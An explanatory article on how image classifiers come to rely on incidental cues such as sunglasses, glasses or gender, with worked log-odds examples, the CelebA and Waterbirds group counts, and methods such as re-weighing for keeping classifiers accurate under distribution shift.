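# Adaptive learning in image classifiers: absorbing variation such as sunglasses, earrings and unusual hair colour

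## How an image classifier learns and why changed appearances matter

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "smiling" or "not smiling". Instead of writing rules for telling the classes apart, its makers collect pictures, attach the correct class to each one (its label), and let a training procedure adjust the program until its answers mostly agree with the labels. The classifier may change its answer when a person puts on sunglasses, takes out earrings or dyes their hair green, even though none of these changes affects whether the person is smiling. Adaptive learning here means keeping a classifier correct as appearances vary, by training it to absorb the variation or by updating it on new images.

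### From pixels to a prediction

To a computer, an image is a grid of whole numbers between 0 and 255, with three for each pixel (red, green and blue). An 800 by 600 photo has 1.44 million of these numbers. The first difficulty listed in *Image Classification* (2025), lecture slides from Stanford's CS231n, is that all of these numbers change when the camera moves, even though the object stays the same.

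The simplest classifier works directly on the pixels. It multiplies each pixel's value by a number called a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and treats the total as the score for a class. Every class has its own weights. A toy example from Stanford CS231n uses four pixels with values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant is 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. The "dog" score is much higher, at 437.9.

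A smile, however, is not defined by the brightness of particular points, so neural networks put many layers of computation before the weighted sum. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and the end result is a list of features. A feature is a number that tends to be high when some pattern is present in the image, such as upturned corners of a mouth or a pair of dark lenses. Many features match nothing that has a name. The whole list for one image is called its embedding. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, write the model as two functions, a feature extractor followed by a prediction head. The head is often a single layer of weighted sums, called the final layer, which works like the four-pixel classifier above but takes features as input instead of pixels.

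A developer can take a large feature extractor that somebody else has trained, usually called a backbone, keep all its weights fixed, or "frozen", and train only a new final layer on top. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) gives a simple example, in which a single linear layer maps the frozen features to scores for 1,000 classes. *DINOv3* (2025) presents one of the best-known backbones of this sort. With only a linear layer on its features, the seven-billion-parameter version reached an average score of 93.0 on twelve smaller image collections, including sets of pets, flowers and cars. According to *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* (2026), such models have increasingly shifted the work from training representations to reusing them. That study used an 86-million-parameter DINOv3, a compressed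 copy of a model that had learned from roughly 1.7 billion unlabelled web images. A backbone trained this way presumably has features for sunglasses as well as for mouths, and the final layer's weights determine how much each feature counts.

One step remains, from scores to a prediction. Scores can be negative or very large, so the classifier converts them into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results:

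$$p_j = \frac{e^{o_j}}{\sum_k e^{o_k}}$$

Here $o_j$ is the score of class $j$. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, shows that with two classes the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. Suppose a photo of a smiling woman in sunglasses gets 2.2 for "smiling" and 1.0 for "not smiling". The difference is 1.2, so the probability of "smiling" is $1/(1+e^{-1.2})$, or about 0.77, and the classifier answers "smiling".

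### What training adjusts

Training needs a measure of how wrong an answer is. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class $y$:

$$L = -\log p_y$$

For the woman in sunglasses, the loss is −log 0.77, or about 0.26. If the label had been "not smiling", the correct class would have received only 0.23, and the loss would have been about 1.46. A classifier that splits its probability evenly between two classes has a loss of 0.69 on every image, while one that gives 99% to the wrong class has a much higher loss of 4.6. Developers minimise the cross-entropy loss rather than the number of mistakes because the loss changes a little with every change in the weights. A tiny change in a weight almost never turns a wrong answer into a right one, so the error count can't be used to work out which way to adjust the weight.

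Training adjusts each weight according to the slope of the loss. For each score, the slope is the predicted probability minus the correct value, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the other. In the example, the slope is 0.77 − 1 = −0.23 for "smiling" and +0.23 for "not smiling". A training step goes against the slope, so it raises the first score and lowers the second. Dive into Deep Learning shows that the slope for a weight in the final layer is the score's slope multiplied by the value of the feature that the weight applies to. The weight therefore changes more when that feature is strong in the photo, and doesn't change when the feature is zero.

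Standard training repeats such steps over the whole collection until the average loss is low. With $n$ training images $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, the quantity to minimise is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where $f$ is the classifier. Statisticians call this average the empirical risk, and the procedure empirical risk minimisation. It is a stand-in. What the developer would like to minimise is the expected loss over all the images the classifier could ever meet, and nobody has those.

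This procedure doesn't determine which features should count. When the woman's photo is labelled "smiling", the label doesn't identify which features show the smile. The step raises the "smiling" weight of every feature with a positive value in the photo, which may include the mouth, the dark lenses and the palm tree behind her. Photos of unsmiling people in sunglasses lower the weight of the lenses again, but only if the collection has enough of them.

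Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a three-layer network to tell stars from moons, using images in which every star stood in the top right or bottom left and every moon in one of the other two corners. At least three rules fit these images equally well: sorting by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. The network used position, although people would use shape. When the researchers broke the link between position and class, its accuracy dropped to random guessing. They argue that the network could not have inferred the intended rule from the training images. They add that a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors all over the image, would have been unable to take this particular shortcut. The choice of design can therefore exclude some rules, but it is hard to see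 how it could help with sunglasses, since a network that can detect the shape of a mouth can also detect the shape of lenses.

### The smile classifier and its four groups

A classifier might be trained to detect smiles using photos in which most smiling people wear sunglasses and most unsmiling people don't. The photos fall into four groups: smiling with sunglasses, smiling without, not smiling with, and not smiling without. A group is the set of images that share a class and an incidental property, which is a visible detail that should not affect the answer. Few photos show smiling people without sunglasses or unsmiling people with them, but these are the only ones where judging by the mouth and judging by the sunglasses give different answers.

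Real collections have this imbalance. CelebA, a public set of celebrity portraits that researchers often use to predict whether hair is blond, contains very few blond men. According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), models trained on it typically learn to use the feature "man" to predict hair colour. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that the largest group has 71,629 of the 162,770 training images and the smallest has 1,387, or 0.9%. A classifier could get every image in the smallest group wrong and still be right on more than 99% of the collection. Standard training minimises the average error over all images, so doing better on such a small group lowers that average only slightly.

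A classifier that relies on sunglasses may still have learned about mouths, judging by evidence from a similar case. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) examined networks that had learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds on photos where the background nearly always matched the bird. Their predictions relied on the background, yet their embeddings captured the features of the birds themselves almost as well as the embeddings of networks trained on photos without that link. The problem was largely how the final layer weighted those features, which is a good reason to consider the features and the final layer separately when diagnosing errors.

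### How images change after training

A classifier's weights usually stay fixed after training. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the traditional arrangement and notes that a frozen model gets worse when the images it meets differ from those it learned from. Such a difference is a distribution shift, meaning that the images or labels occur with different frequencies in use than in training. No method protects against every such shift. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the extreme case, in which the images stay the same but every cat becomes a "dog" and every dog a "cat". Without labels, no method could detect this change. A description of a shift must therefore specify what changes and what stays the same. The standard definitions do this with probabilities, where $x$ is the image and $y$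 the label.

Under covariate shift, the mix of images, $P(x)$, changes, but the right label for any given image, $P(y \mid x)$, does not. For example, more people wear sunglasses in summer, whether or not they are smiling, but a photo correctly labelled "smiling" in March would still have the same correct label in July.

In label shift, the classes become more or less common, so $P(y)$ changes, but the distribution of images within each class, $P(x \mid y)$, stays the same. For example, more people smile in photos taken at a wedding, but guests with each expression look like the people with that expression in the training photos. Sunglasses also become more common if smiling people tended to wear them in the training photos. Dive into Deep Learning notes that covariate shift and label shift can hold at the same time when the image fully determines the label, as a clearly visible mouth more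 or less does.

Concept shift is a change in the labelling itself. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines it as a change in $P(y \mid x)$ while $P(x)$ stays the same. For example, a photo agency that used to accept closed-mouth smiles might decide that only visible teeth qualify, so the same image would now get a different label. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) ranks this as the hardest of the standard shifts because the learned link between image and label no longer holds, whereas reweighting the training images or aligning their features can often partly correct for the others. If the new definition is far from the old one, collecting new labels is about the best the agency can do.

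The change that matters most for accessories does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Suppose the smile classifier was trained on photos in which sunglasses went with smiling, and it moves to an airport where unsmiling guards wear sunglasses and smiling passengers do not. The shares of smiling people and of people in sunglasses may be the same as in the training photos, but the combination has changed. Liu and colleagues call this environmental change, and they define it by splitting the image into two features. The first feature (here the mouth) has the same link to the label in every setting, while the second (the sunglasses) has a link that differs between settings. They treat this as a special case of covariate shift because the groups are the same and only their proportions have changed. This is correct for the image as a whole, since the mouth is still visible and still determines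 the label. But if the classifier relies on the sunglasses, the move has much the same effect as a concept shift, because sunglasses now go with "not smiling". The remedy is different, though, because the old labels are all still correct.

Yang and colleagues likewise describe training and use as two mixtures of the same groups in different proportions. They distinguish cases where the link between a property and a class changes from cases where a property is merely rare. They also single out properties that are absent from training, as when nobody in the photos had green hair. Changing the weight given to each training photo cannot help in that case, because none of the photos show the property.

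Developers ordinarily check a classifier on held-out images, which they set aside at random before training. This guards against a classifier that has merely memorised its training photos, but not against one that will fail in a new setting such as the airport. A random split gives the held-out photos the same link between sunglasses and smiling as the training photos, so a classifier that relies on sunglasses still scores well. Collecting more photos from the same source only makes that score more precise. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. Dive into Deep Learning describes a roadside detector for self-driving cars that was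 trained partly on scenes from a game engine, which drew every roadside with the same texture. The detector worked very well on test scenes from that engine but failed in a real car.

If every smiling person in the source wore sunglasses and no unsmiling person did, testing on held-out photos could not distinguish the two rules. The smile collection has some exceptions, and a few will appear in the held-out set, but they are too rare to change the overall accuracy much. They help distinguish the rules only if someone counts the errors on each group separately.

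## Deciding which visual differences the classifier should ignore

Counting errors on each group only helps if the developer has chosen the right groups, which means deciding which properties should not affect the answer. Even for the smile classifier, this decision involves a tradeoff. People smile with their mouths, which is a reason to ignore sunglasses. But in the training photos, sunglasses are good evidence of whether someone is smiling, possibly better than a blurry mouth, so a classifier that ignores them will make some avoidable mistakes.

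### Two ways to adapt

"Adaptive learning" has no single technical meaning. Teachers use the term for software that adjusts lessons to each pupil. In machine learning, *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) defines it as updating a model during operation, when the relation between inputs and labels changes. The model makes a prediction, receives the correct label some time later, and uses the error to adjust. The survey adds that the terminology is not well established, so researchers have developed similar strategies under different names. Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system may have "adaptiveness". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain this as an ability to learn during use, after which the same input may produce a different result.

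A smile classifier that learned to disregard sunglasses before release and never changed afterwards is not adaptive by either definition, but it would still cope with a change in who wears sunglasses. A useful definition for accessories and hair dye therefore has to include two routes. A developer can train the classifier to disregard a property, so that its answers stay the same when the property changes. Or the developer can keep the property as a cue and re-weigh it on new images, so that sunglasses count towards "smiling" at the beach and towards "not smiling" at an airport where stern guards wear them. With re-weighing, two identical photos may get different answers in the two places, even though the expression is the same.

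Both routes are alternatives to rigid feature reliance, in which a classifier keeps giving a cue the weight it learned in training even after the cue's link to the class has changed. Fixed weights alone do not make a classifier rigid in this sense. For example, a frozen classifier that detects smiles from the mouth still works, because the link between the mouth and smiling has not changed. Frequent updates do not prevent rigidity if they leave the weight given to sunglasses unchanged.

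### What ignoring the sunglasses costs

Suppose half the people in the photos are smiling and the classifier has only two cues, the mouth and sunglasses, each of which indicates either smiling or not smiling. The mouth cue is right 85% of the time for both classes, with errors because some faces are blurred or turned away. In the training photos, 95% of smiling people wear sunglasses and 95% of unsmiling people don't. Suppose also that the cues are independent given the class, so that among smiling people the mouth cue is wrong equally often with and without sunglasses.

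The strength of each cue is easiest to compare in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that the cue is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

$$\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.73 \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.94$$

With independent cues, log-odds add up. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves the general formula, where $m$ is the mouth cue, $s$ the sunglasses, $y$ the class and $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$:

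$$\operatorname{logit} P(y \mid m, s) = \operatorname{logit} P(y \mid m) + \operatorname{logit} P(y \mid s) - \operatorname{logit} P(y)$$

The last term is zero when the classes are equally common. If both cues point to "smiling", the total is 4.68 and the probability of a smile is about 99%. If they disagree, the sunglasses outweigh the mouth by 2.94 − 1.73 = 1.21, which gives the class they indicate a probability of about 77%. The best rule for the training photos therefore always chooses the class indicated by the sunglasses, and the mouth only affects how probable that class is. No other use of the two cues gives a lower expected error on such photos, so a network that learns this rule has not been unlucky in training.

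The result depends on how reliable the mouth cue is. If it were right 97% of the time, its log-odds would be 3.48 and the best rule would follow the mouth. Similarly, the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports that models tend to learn shortcuts when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones. Sharper photos could therefore help even if the share of sunglasses stayed the same. They might not be enough, because the survey also reports that standard training tends to produce models that rely on whichever cue is easier to learn, and dark lenses are presumably easier to learn than a slight smile.

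The table gives the accuracy of three rules when the link between sunglasses and smiling changes but everything else stays the same.

| Rule | Sunglasses match the label 95% of the time | 50% of the time | 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed training rule | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Mouth only | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Re-weighed rule | 95% | 85% | 95% |

At 50%, the sunglasses have log-odds of zero, so the re-weighted rule relies on the mouth. At 5%, their log-odds are −2.94, and the rule treats sunglasses as a sign that the person is not smiling.

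Ignoring the sunglasses lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points while the training link holds, but raises it by 35 points when the link disappears and by 80 when it reverses. Using or ignoring them gives equal accuracy when they match the label in 85% of photos, which is the reliability of the mouth cue. If some photos come from places like the training set and the rest from places with no link, relying on the sunglasses is more accurate on average only if more than 78% of the photos come from the familiar places. If the link is reversed in the other places, that threshold rises to 89%.

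Re-weighing seems to combine the advantages of both approaches, and experiments on artificial data support this. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* describes a test very similar to this calculation. One cue matched the label in 75% of the examples in every set. The other matched it in 95% and 70% of the examples in two training sets, but in only 10% of the test examples. Standard training reached 9.9% accuracy, a method that used only the stable cue reached 74.9%, and re-weighing reached 89.2%, close to the best possible score of about 90%. Re-weighing used no labels from the test set, which is possible under certain assumptions. It also reached 88.6% in a variant where the cues were not independent. The gains were much smaller with real pictures. On PACS, a collection of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, re-weighing added two to three percentage points to the same model's accuracy.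 On a set of medical images, all the methods performed about equally well after proper tuning.

*Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) varied the link between cue and label in 21 steps, first with coloured digits and then with chest X-rays. The fixed model got steadily worse as the link moved away from its training value, while the models that ignored the cue stayed level. The re-weighed model's results formed a U that touched those models' level line where cue and label had no link. In the X-rays, the label was fluid around the lungs and the cue was the patient's sex. Sex, though irrelevant to the question, was easier to detect than the fluid, scoring 0.973 against 0.861 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

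These averages don't show who gets the wrong answers. In the two-cue example, the fixed rule is right about every smiling person in sunglasses and wrong about every smiling person without them, while the mouth-only rule is right 85% of the time in all four groups. Re-weighing does not help people who differ from the local habit. At the beach it gives the same answers as the fixed rule, and at the airport it is wrong about every smiling passenger in sunglasses. A real classifier would have a graded mouth cue, so a very broad grin could outweigh the sunglasses, but people who differ from the local habit would still get more wrong answers. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some ideas of equal treatment rule out relying on such features. They reply that these ideas are often meant to make models work well in populations with a different make-up, which re-weighing can achieve. Their reply is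 fair for populations, but it does not address the errors re-weighing makes about individuals such as the smiling passenger in sunglasses.

Their results for hair colour show the size of the trade-off. On CelebA, where the cue for blond hair is the person's sex, standard training gave 95.9% accuracy on average and 80.8% in the worst group. Discarding photos until all groups were the same size lowered the average to 93.4% but raised the worst group to 87.1%. The researchers tuned the models separately for each measure, so a single model may not have both scores. For most purposes, gaining 6.3 points in the worst group seems worth losing 2.5 on average.

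Re-weighing also requires a batch of photos from the new place, and Sun and colleagues' method needs training photos labelled for the cue as well as the class. Re-weighing assumes, too, that smiling people in sunglasses look the same in both places. A classifier that receives single photos from unknown places can't re-weigh, so the developer's practical choice is whether to make it ignore the sunglasses.

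### Sorting properties by the question asked

So far it was obvious which cue belonged to the question. In general this depends on what the question is. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses the example of waterbirds and landbirds. If the question is what kind of bird a photo shows, the background should not count. If the question is about the bird's habitat, the background is relevant and the features of the bird become the spurious ones. Nobody can therefore write a list of properties that every face classifier should ignore. A developer has to sort them again for each question, for example like this:

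1. Write the question precisely enough that two people would agree on the answer. "What colour is her hair?" leaves open whether dye counts, whereas "What colour is the hair in this photo?" does not.
2. Imagine changing one property and leaving everything else as it is. If the correct answer changes, the property is class-defining. If it doesn't, the property is incidental.
3. Check whether an incidental property covers up something that the classifier needs to see.
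4. If an incidental property nevertheless goes with the answer, ask whether the link will hold wherever the classifier is going to work, whether people can change the property at will, and who would get the wrong answers. Ignore the property if any of this is a worry.

A smile classifier should ignore sunglasses according to these steps, because taking them off does not end a smile, they leave the mouth visible, and their correlation with smiling changes in other settings, such as an airport.

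Whether a classifier should ignore glasses depends on the question it answers. The US standards agency NIST runs separate tests of software that answers different questions about face photos, including whether two photos show the same person, how old someone is, and how good the photo is. Software that checks identity should ignore glasses, because taking them off doesn't change who someone is. Software that checks whether someone is wearing glasses has to detect them, and a passport office checking whether a photo is usable may have to reject it because of sunglasses. A developer who builds several classifiers on one frozen backbone should therefore not remove information about glasses from its features. It is safer to give that information no weight in the final layers of the classifiers that should ignore it.

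A classifier that detects glasses also needs to ignore incidental features. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) compared two such classifiers, both with high test accuracy. They responded very differently to controlled changes in generated faces, and one relied more on features unrelated to glasses.

Hair colour is usually incidental, but it can also define the class. When the label is blond hair, changing the hair to brown changes the correct answer, but replacing a woman with a man who has the same hair does not. Gender is therefore incidental, even though Bell and Wang (2026) report in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that 95% of the blond people in CelebA's images are women. If a developer had trained the backbone to ignore hair colour, perhaps to recognise people after they dye their hair, this classifier could not identify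 blond hair.

Age is harder because the second step fails. Putting on glasses doesn't make anyone older, so glasses are incidental. Removing the wrinkles from a photo doesn't make the person younger either, yet an age classifier that ignored wrinkles would be useless. One solution is to predict apparent age, the age that human observers would guess. *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in aging clock models* (2023), a review, describes a network that predicted both real and apparent age. Wrinkles are class-defining for apparent age, and glasses may be too if they make observers guess higher. For real age, everything visible in the photo is evidence but nothing settles the answer, so only the fourth step can sort these properties.

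Wrinkles are a fairly reliable cue to age because they are hard to add or remove. Grey hair is less reliable because people dye it. Glasses are also evidence of age, since many people start to need reading glasses in their forties, but plenty of children wear them too, and anyone can put on a pair. Whether the classifier should ignore glasses therefore depends on its use. NIST notes that age-estimation software might control who can buy alcohol or see adult content online. If glasses raised the estimate, a fifteen-year-old could borrow a pair to seem older, and a young adult without glasses might have to show more proof than a classmate who wears them. Glasses may be worth keeping as a cue when the software estimates the average age of people in an old photo archive, where nobody has a reason to cheat.

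Age classifiers may not rely much on glasses. *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (2021) reports how one widely used model responded to edits of a handful of faces. Removing glasses had only a minor effect, with no clear direction, while turning the hair grey made people seem considerably older. *Identifying individual facial expressions by deconstructing a neural network* (2016) examined an older network, in which sagging eyelids were the strongest sign of age and grey hair mattered only some of the time. These results may not hold for other models, but they suggest that a developer should measure the effect of a suspected cue before putting a lot of work into removing it.

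Sunglasses cause an age classifier a different problem because they hide the eyelids. The review of ageing models reports that the eyes were among the most important areas for infants, adults and seniors. *Periocular Soft Biometrics* (2026), a survey of what software can infer from the eye region alone, gives a mean error of 3.63 years for the best age-estimation method on a database with controlled conditions. Everyday photos are much harder, and on one collection of them, sorting people into minors, adults and seniors by the eye region was correct only 60.2% of the time.

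Sunglasses thus add an irrelevant object and hide relevant evidence. The lenses should not push the estimate up or down, but hiding the eyes should make it less certain. If the developer instead requires the same output with the same confidence whether or not the person wears sunglasses, the easiest way to meet that requirement in training is for the classifier to stop using the eyes, which makes it worse for everyone. Face recognition has a similar difficulty, since the eyes also help to tell people apart. An online shop that checks ages can ask the customer to take the sunglasses off. Sunglasses also break the assumption behind the two-cue calculation, because they change how reliable another cue is, so the log-odds can no longer simply be added.

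### What "spurious" means

Researchers would call the sunglasses in the smile classifier a spurious cue, but for different reasons. Bell and Wang counted the reasons given in 287 papers on the subject, some of which gave more than one. The most common reasons were that a spurious correlation does not generalise to new data (44%), is irrelevant to the task (36%), causes harm (28%) or is not one a person would use (18%). Only 4% used the statistical definition, that a correlation is spurious if it is not causal.

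Under the causal definition, two things have a genuine link if changing one would change the other. Sunny weather makes people both wear sunglasses and smile, but handing out sunglasses would not make people smile, so that link is spurious. Ageing makes people need glasses, so the link between age and glasses is causal, although it runs from the label to the cue. Glasses are therefore not spurious under this definition, even at the alcohol counter, where they are a bad cue. Useful cues can also be spurious under it. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight, which both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but the brightness of the night would help to predict the tide.

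A definition based on stability avoids this problem because it depends only on whether the link is the same everywhere. In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, a feature is stable if the probability of the label given the feature does not depend on the setting. Taken literally, this is very strict. Suppose a mouth cue is right 85% of the time for each class. When it points to "smiling", it is right 85% of the time in the training photos but 98% of the time at a wedding where 90% of the guests are smiling. The mouth is therefore an unstable feature too, although nothing about mouths has changed. Sun and colleagues instead assume that images with a given class and incidental property look the same everywhere, which allows smiles to become more common. But any version needs a list of settings, because almost any correlation breaks in some imaginable setting and would otherwise count as spurious.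 Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely provide such a list.

Many developers would call a cue spurious if they did not mean the classifier to use it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* takes this view and points out that it applies however strongly the cue is linked to the label. If every smiling person in the collection wore sunglasses and nobody else did, the sunglasses would predict the "smiling" label perfectly and would still be spurious. This definition is hard to apply when developers' intentions are vague, as they often are. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". Bell and Wang describe a photo in ImageNet, a large public image collection, of an angler holding up a fish. The label is the name of the fish, so the angler counts as irrelevant, but only because the list of classes has no entry for anglers.

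Comparing the classifier with people helps specify which differences it should ignore. Geirhos and colleagues show an image of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. Standard networks classify it as an elephant, although people see a cat. However, human judgement is not always the right standard. Geirhos and colleagues note that in medicine the goal may be to do better than people. Glasses may also well influence someone guessing a stranger's age.

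Finally, a cue can be spurious because using it hurts people. *StylisticBias* (2026) tested how appearance details affect the social judgements of AI models that take both images and text. Multiple piercings shifted the study's score by −0.023 for male faces and +0.011 for female ones, so the same jewellery worked against men and in favour of women. Stable links can also cause harm. Bell and Wang cite software that detects abusive comments. Minority groups are frequent targets of abuse, so a model that treats mentions of them as a sign of abuse will also flag harmless comments.

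Under all the definitions, the sunglasses are spurious for the smile classifier, at least if its mistakes matter to someone, and lenses and frames are not spurious for a classifier that detects whether a person is wearing glasses. The definitions differ on whether glasses are a spurious sign of age and whether gender is a spurious sign of blond hair.

| Cue and question | Not causal | Not stable | Not intended | Harmful in use |
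|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses, for "smiling?" | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious if errors have consequences |
| Glasses, for real age | Not spurious | Spurious if the link differs between places | Depends on the developer | Spurious at an age check, hardly in an archive |
| Gender, for "blond hair?" | Arguable, since gender may influence who dyes their hair | Spurious if customs differ | Spurious | Rarely serious |
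| Lenses and frames, for "wearing glasses?" | Not spurious | Not spurious | Not spurious | Not spurious |

Bell and Wang say that researchers treat the link between gender and blond hair as spurious because gender is a sensitive attribute, even though using it to predict hair colour is unlikely to do much harm. That seems a weak reason, and a better one is that the classifier was asked to identify hair colour.

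The intended question is the best starting point for building a classifier, because the developer can write it down before seeing any data. Stability and harm then help the developer decide how to treat incidental cues that carry real information, such as glasses in an age estimate. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) defines spurious features as ones that appear together with the object and that the classifier picks up. A spurious cue is then an incidental property that occurs with a class in the training images and that the classifier uses to predict that class. The second condition is needed because a property may occur with a class in those images without affecting the classifier's answers. The developer can find the link to the class in the photos, but has to test the classifier to find out whether it uses the property.

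## Finding accessories that the training images tie to a class

Before training, a developer can look for links between accessories and classes by counting how many images of each class show a given property. This count requires only labels. Experiments on how networks learn give a fair idea of which links to worry about.

### Counting images by group

CelebA, the collection of celebrity portraits, is convenient for this because each photo has 40 yes-or-no labels. Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, list the groups for hair colour and gender in the standard training set of 162,770 images:

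| CelebA training images | Not blond | Blond | Share blond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 71,629 | 22,880 | 24% |
| Men | 66,874 | 1,387 | 2% |

The odds of the label "blond" are about 15 times higher for a woman than for a man, a difference of 2.7 in log-odds. This link is weaker than the one in the smile example, where putting on sunglasses moves the log-odds by 5.9. Gender alone can't decide the answer, because most women in CelebA aren't blond either. A classifier given only the gender would be most accurate if it always answered "not blond", which is right for 85% of the images but misses every blond person. Gender matters when the hair colour is unclear, for instance in bad light, and a man then needs blonder hair than a woman to be labelled "blond".

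This is enough to cause many errors. A network that Chakraborty and colleagues trained in the standard way was right on 95.9% of the test images but on only 41.1% of those in the worst group, blond men. Sun and colleagues reached 80.8% by tuning for that group, which shows how much the details of training matter. The test set has only 180 blond men, so each one changes the group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

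Waterbirds is the artificial counterpart. Its makers cut birds out of photos and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (an ocean or a lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). This let them choose how often bird and background matched, and they made the two match in 95% of the 4,795 training images.

| Waterbirds training images | Landbird | Waterbird | Share waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land background | 3,498 | 56 | 2% |
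| Water background | 184 | 1,057 | 85% |

In log-odds, this link is 5.9, the same as for the sunglasses. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images but only half of the test images, where each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. CelebA's test set has about the same imbalance as its training set, so a high average accuracy there is less reassuring.

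Once a count shows a link, the developer should find out where it comes from. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates links that exist in the world from links that arise in collecting the data. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so more photos of them will probably show the same link. But if the smiling photos came from holiday albums and the unsmiling ones from passport offices, photos from other sources would weaken the link between sunglasses and smiling.

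### How an imbalance becomes a spurious cue

The process starts with the first training step. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a toy classifier with two features, here the mouth and the sunglasses. The label $y$ is +1 for "smiling" and −1 for "not smiling", and $a$ is +1 with sunglasses and −1 without. The mouth feature has the value $\beta_c y$ and the sunglasses feature $\beta_s a$, where the two $\beta$s are the strengths of the features. The sunglasses match the label with probability $\alpha$. The spurious cue dominates if

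$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

The condition is easy to understand if both weights start at zero, because the first step then changes each weight in proportion to the average of its feature times the label. This average is $\beta_c$ for the mouth. For the sunglasses it is $\beta_s(2\alpha-1)$, because photos where the sunglasses don't match the label cancel part of the contribution from photos where they do. If sunglasses match the label 95% of the time, they get the larger weight when their feature is more than 1.11 times as strong as the mouth feature. If they match only 75% of the time, their feature has to be more than twice as strong.

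Suppose the match is 95% and the sunglasses feature is twice as strong as the mouth feature, with $\beta_s = 2$ and $\beta_c = 1$. Every photo starts with a loss of 0.69. A first step of size 1 produces a weight of 0.5 for the mouth and 0.9 for the sunglasses. For a photo where the two agree, the score for the correct class is 0.5 + 1.8 = 2.3, and the loss drops to 0.10. For an exception, such as a smiling person without sunglasses, the score is 0.5 − 1.8 = −1.3, and the loss rises to 1.54. The average loss, which standard training minimises, still falls from 0.69 to 0.17.

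*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* trained a linear model on artificial data of this kind, and the highest loss among the exceptions changed at the boundary the formula predicts. Real networks have no single number for the strength of a feature, but they learn some features more easily than others. Researchers call the tendency to settle on simple functions simplicity bias. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a well-known 2020 demonstration by Shah and colleagues, who joined pairs of small pictures into one image. One class combined a handwritten 0 with a car, the other a handwritten 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to tell the classes apart. The networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit, so swapping the vehicle made no difference. Larger networks and several other changes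 to the training did not help.

That result may understate how much the networks had learned. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* repeats the task with a method that treats a network's top-ranked components as its most important features, and reports that networks generally do use the vehicles. Both findings can be true if a network can contain a feature that hardly affects its final answer.

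The training algorithm also affects which cue a classifier learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a pixel that indicated the class to images of handwritten digits and compared two optimisers, the procedures that turn slopes into weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) learns the dominant feature first, while Muon, a newer optimiser, learns the features at a more even pace. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, which left the digit as the dominant feature. When the pixel was bright, SGD learned it first and Muon did better. Dark lenses in the middle of a face are presumably more like the bright pixel.

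After the first training step, the exceptions influence the updates more as their loss grows. In the example with two features, they are 5% of the photos but account for 31% of the next change in the weight on the mouth feature. Because the mouth feature in this example is never wrong, the classifier would get the exceptions right too after enough further steps. A large network can instead lower their loss by memorising them. It may learn that the woman with the striped scarf is smiling, which doesn't help it classify photos of anyone else.

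Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained networks of different sizes on CelebA, giving more weight to images from small groups so that all four groups counted equally. The smallest network got 12.4% of its worst group wrong in training and 25.6% in testing. As the networks grew, the training error fell to zero, but the test error on the worst group rose above 60%. The error rose similarly on Waterbirds, from 26.6% for a small model to at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit every training image. Without the extra weight, error on the worst group was high at every network size.

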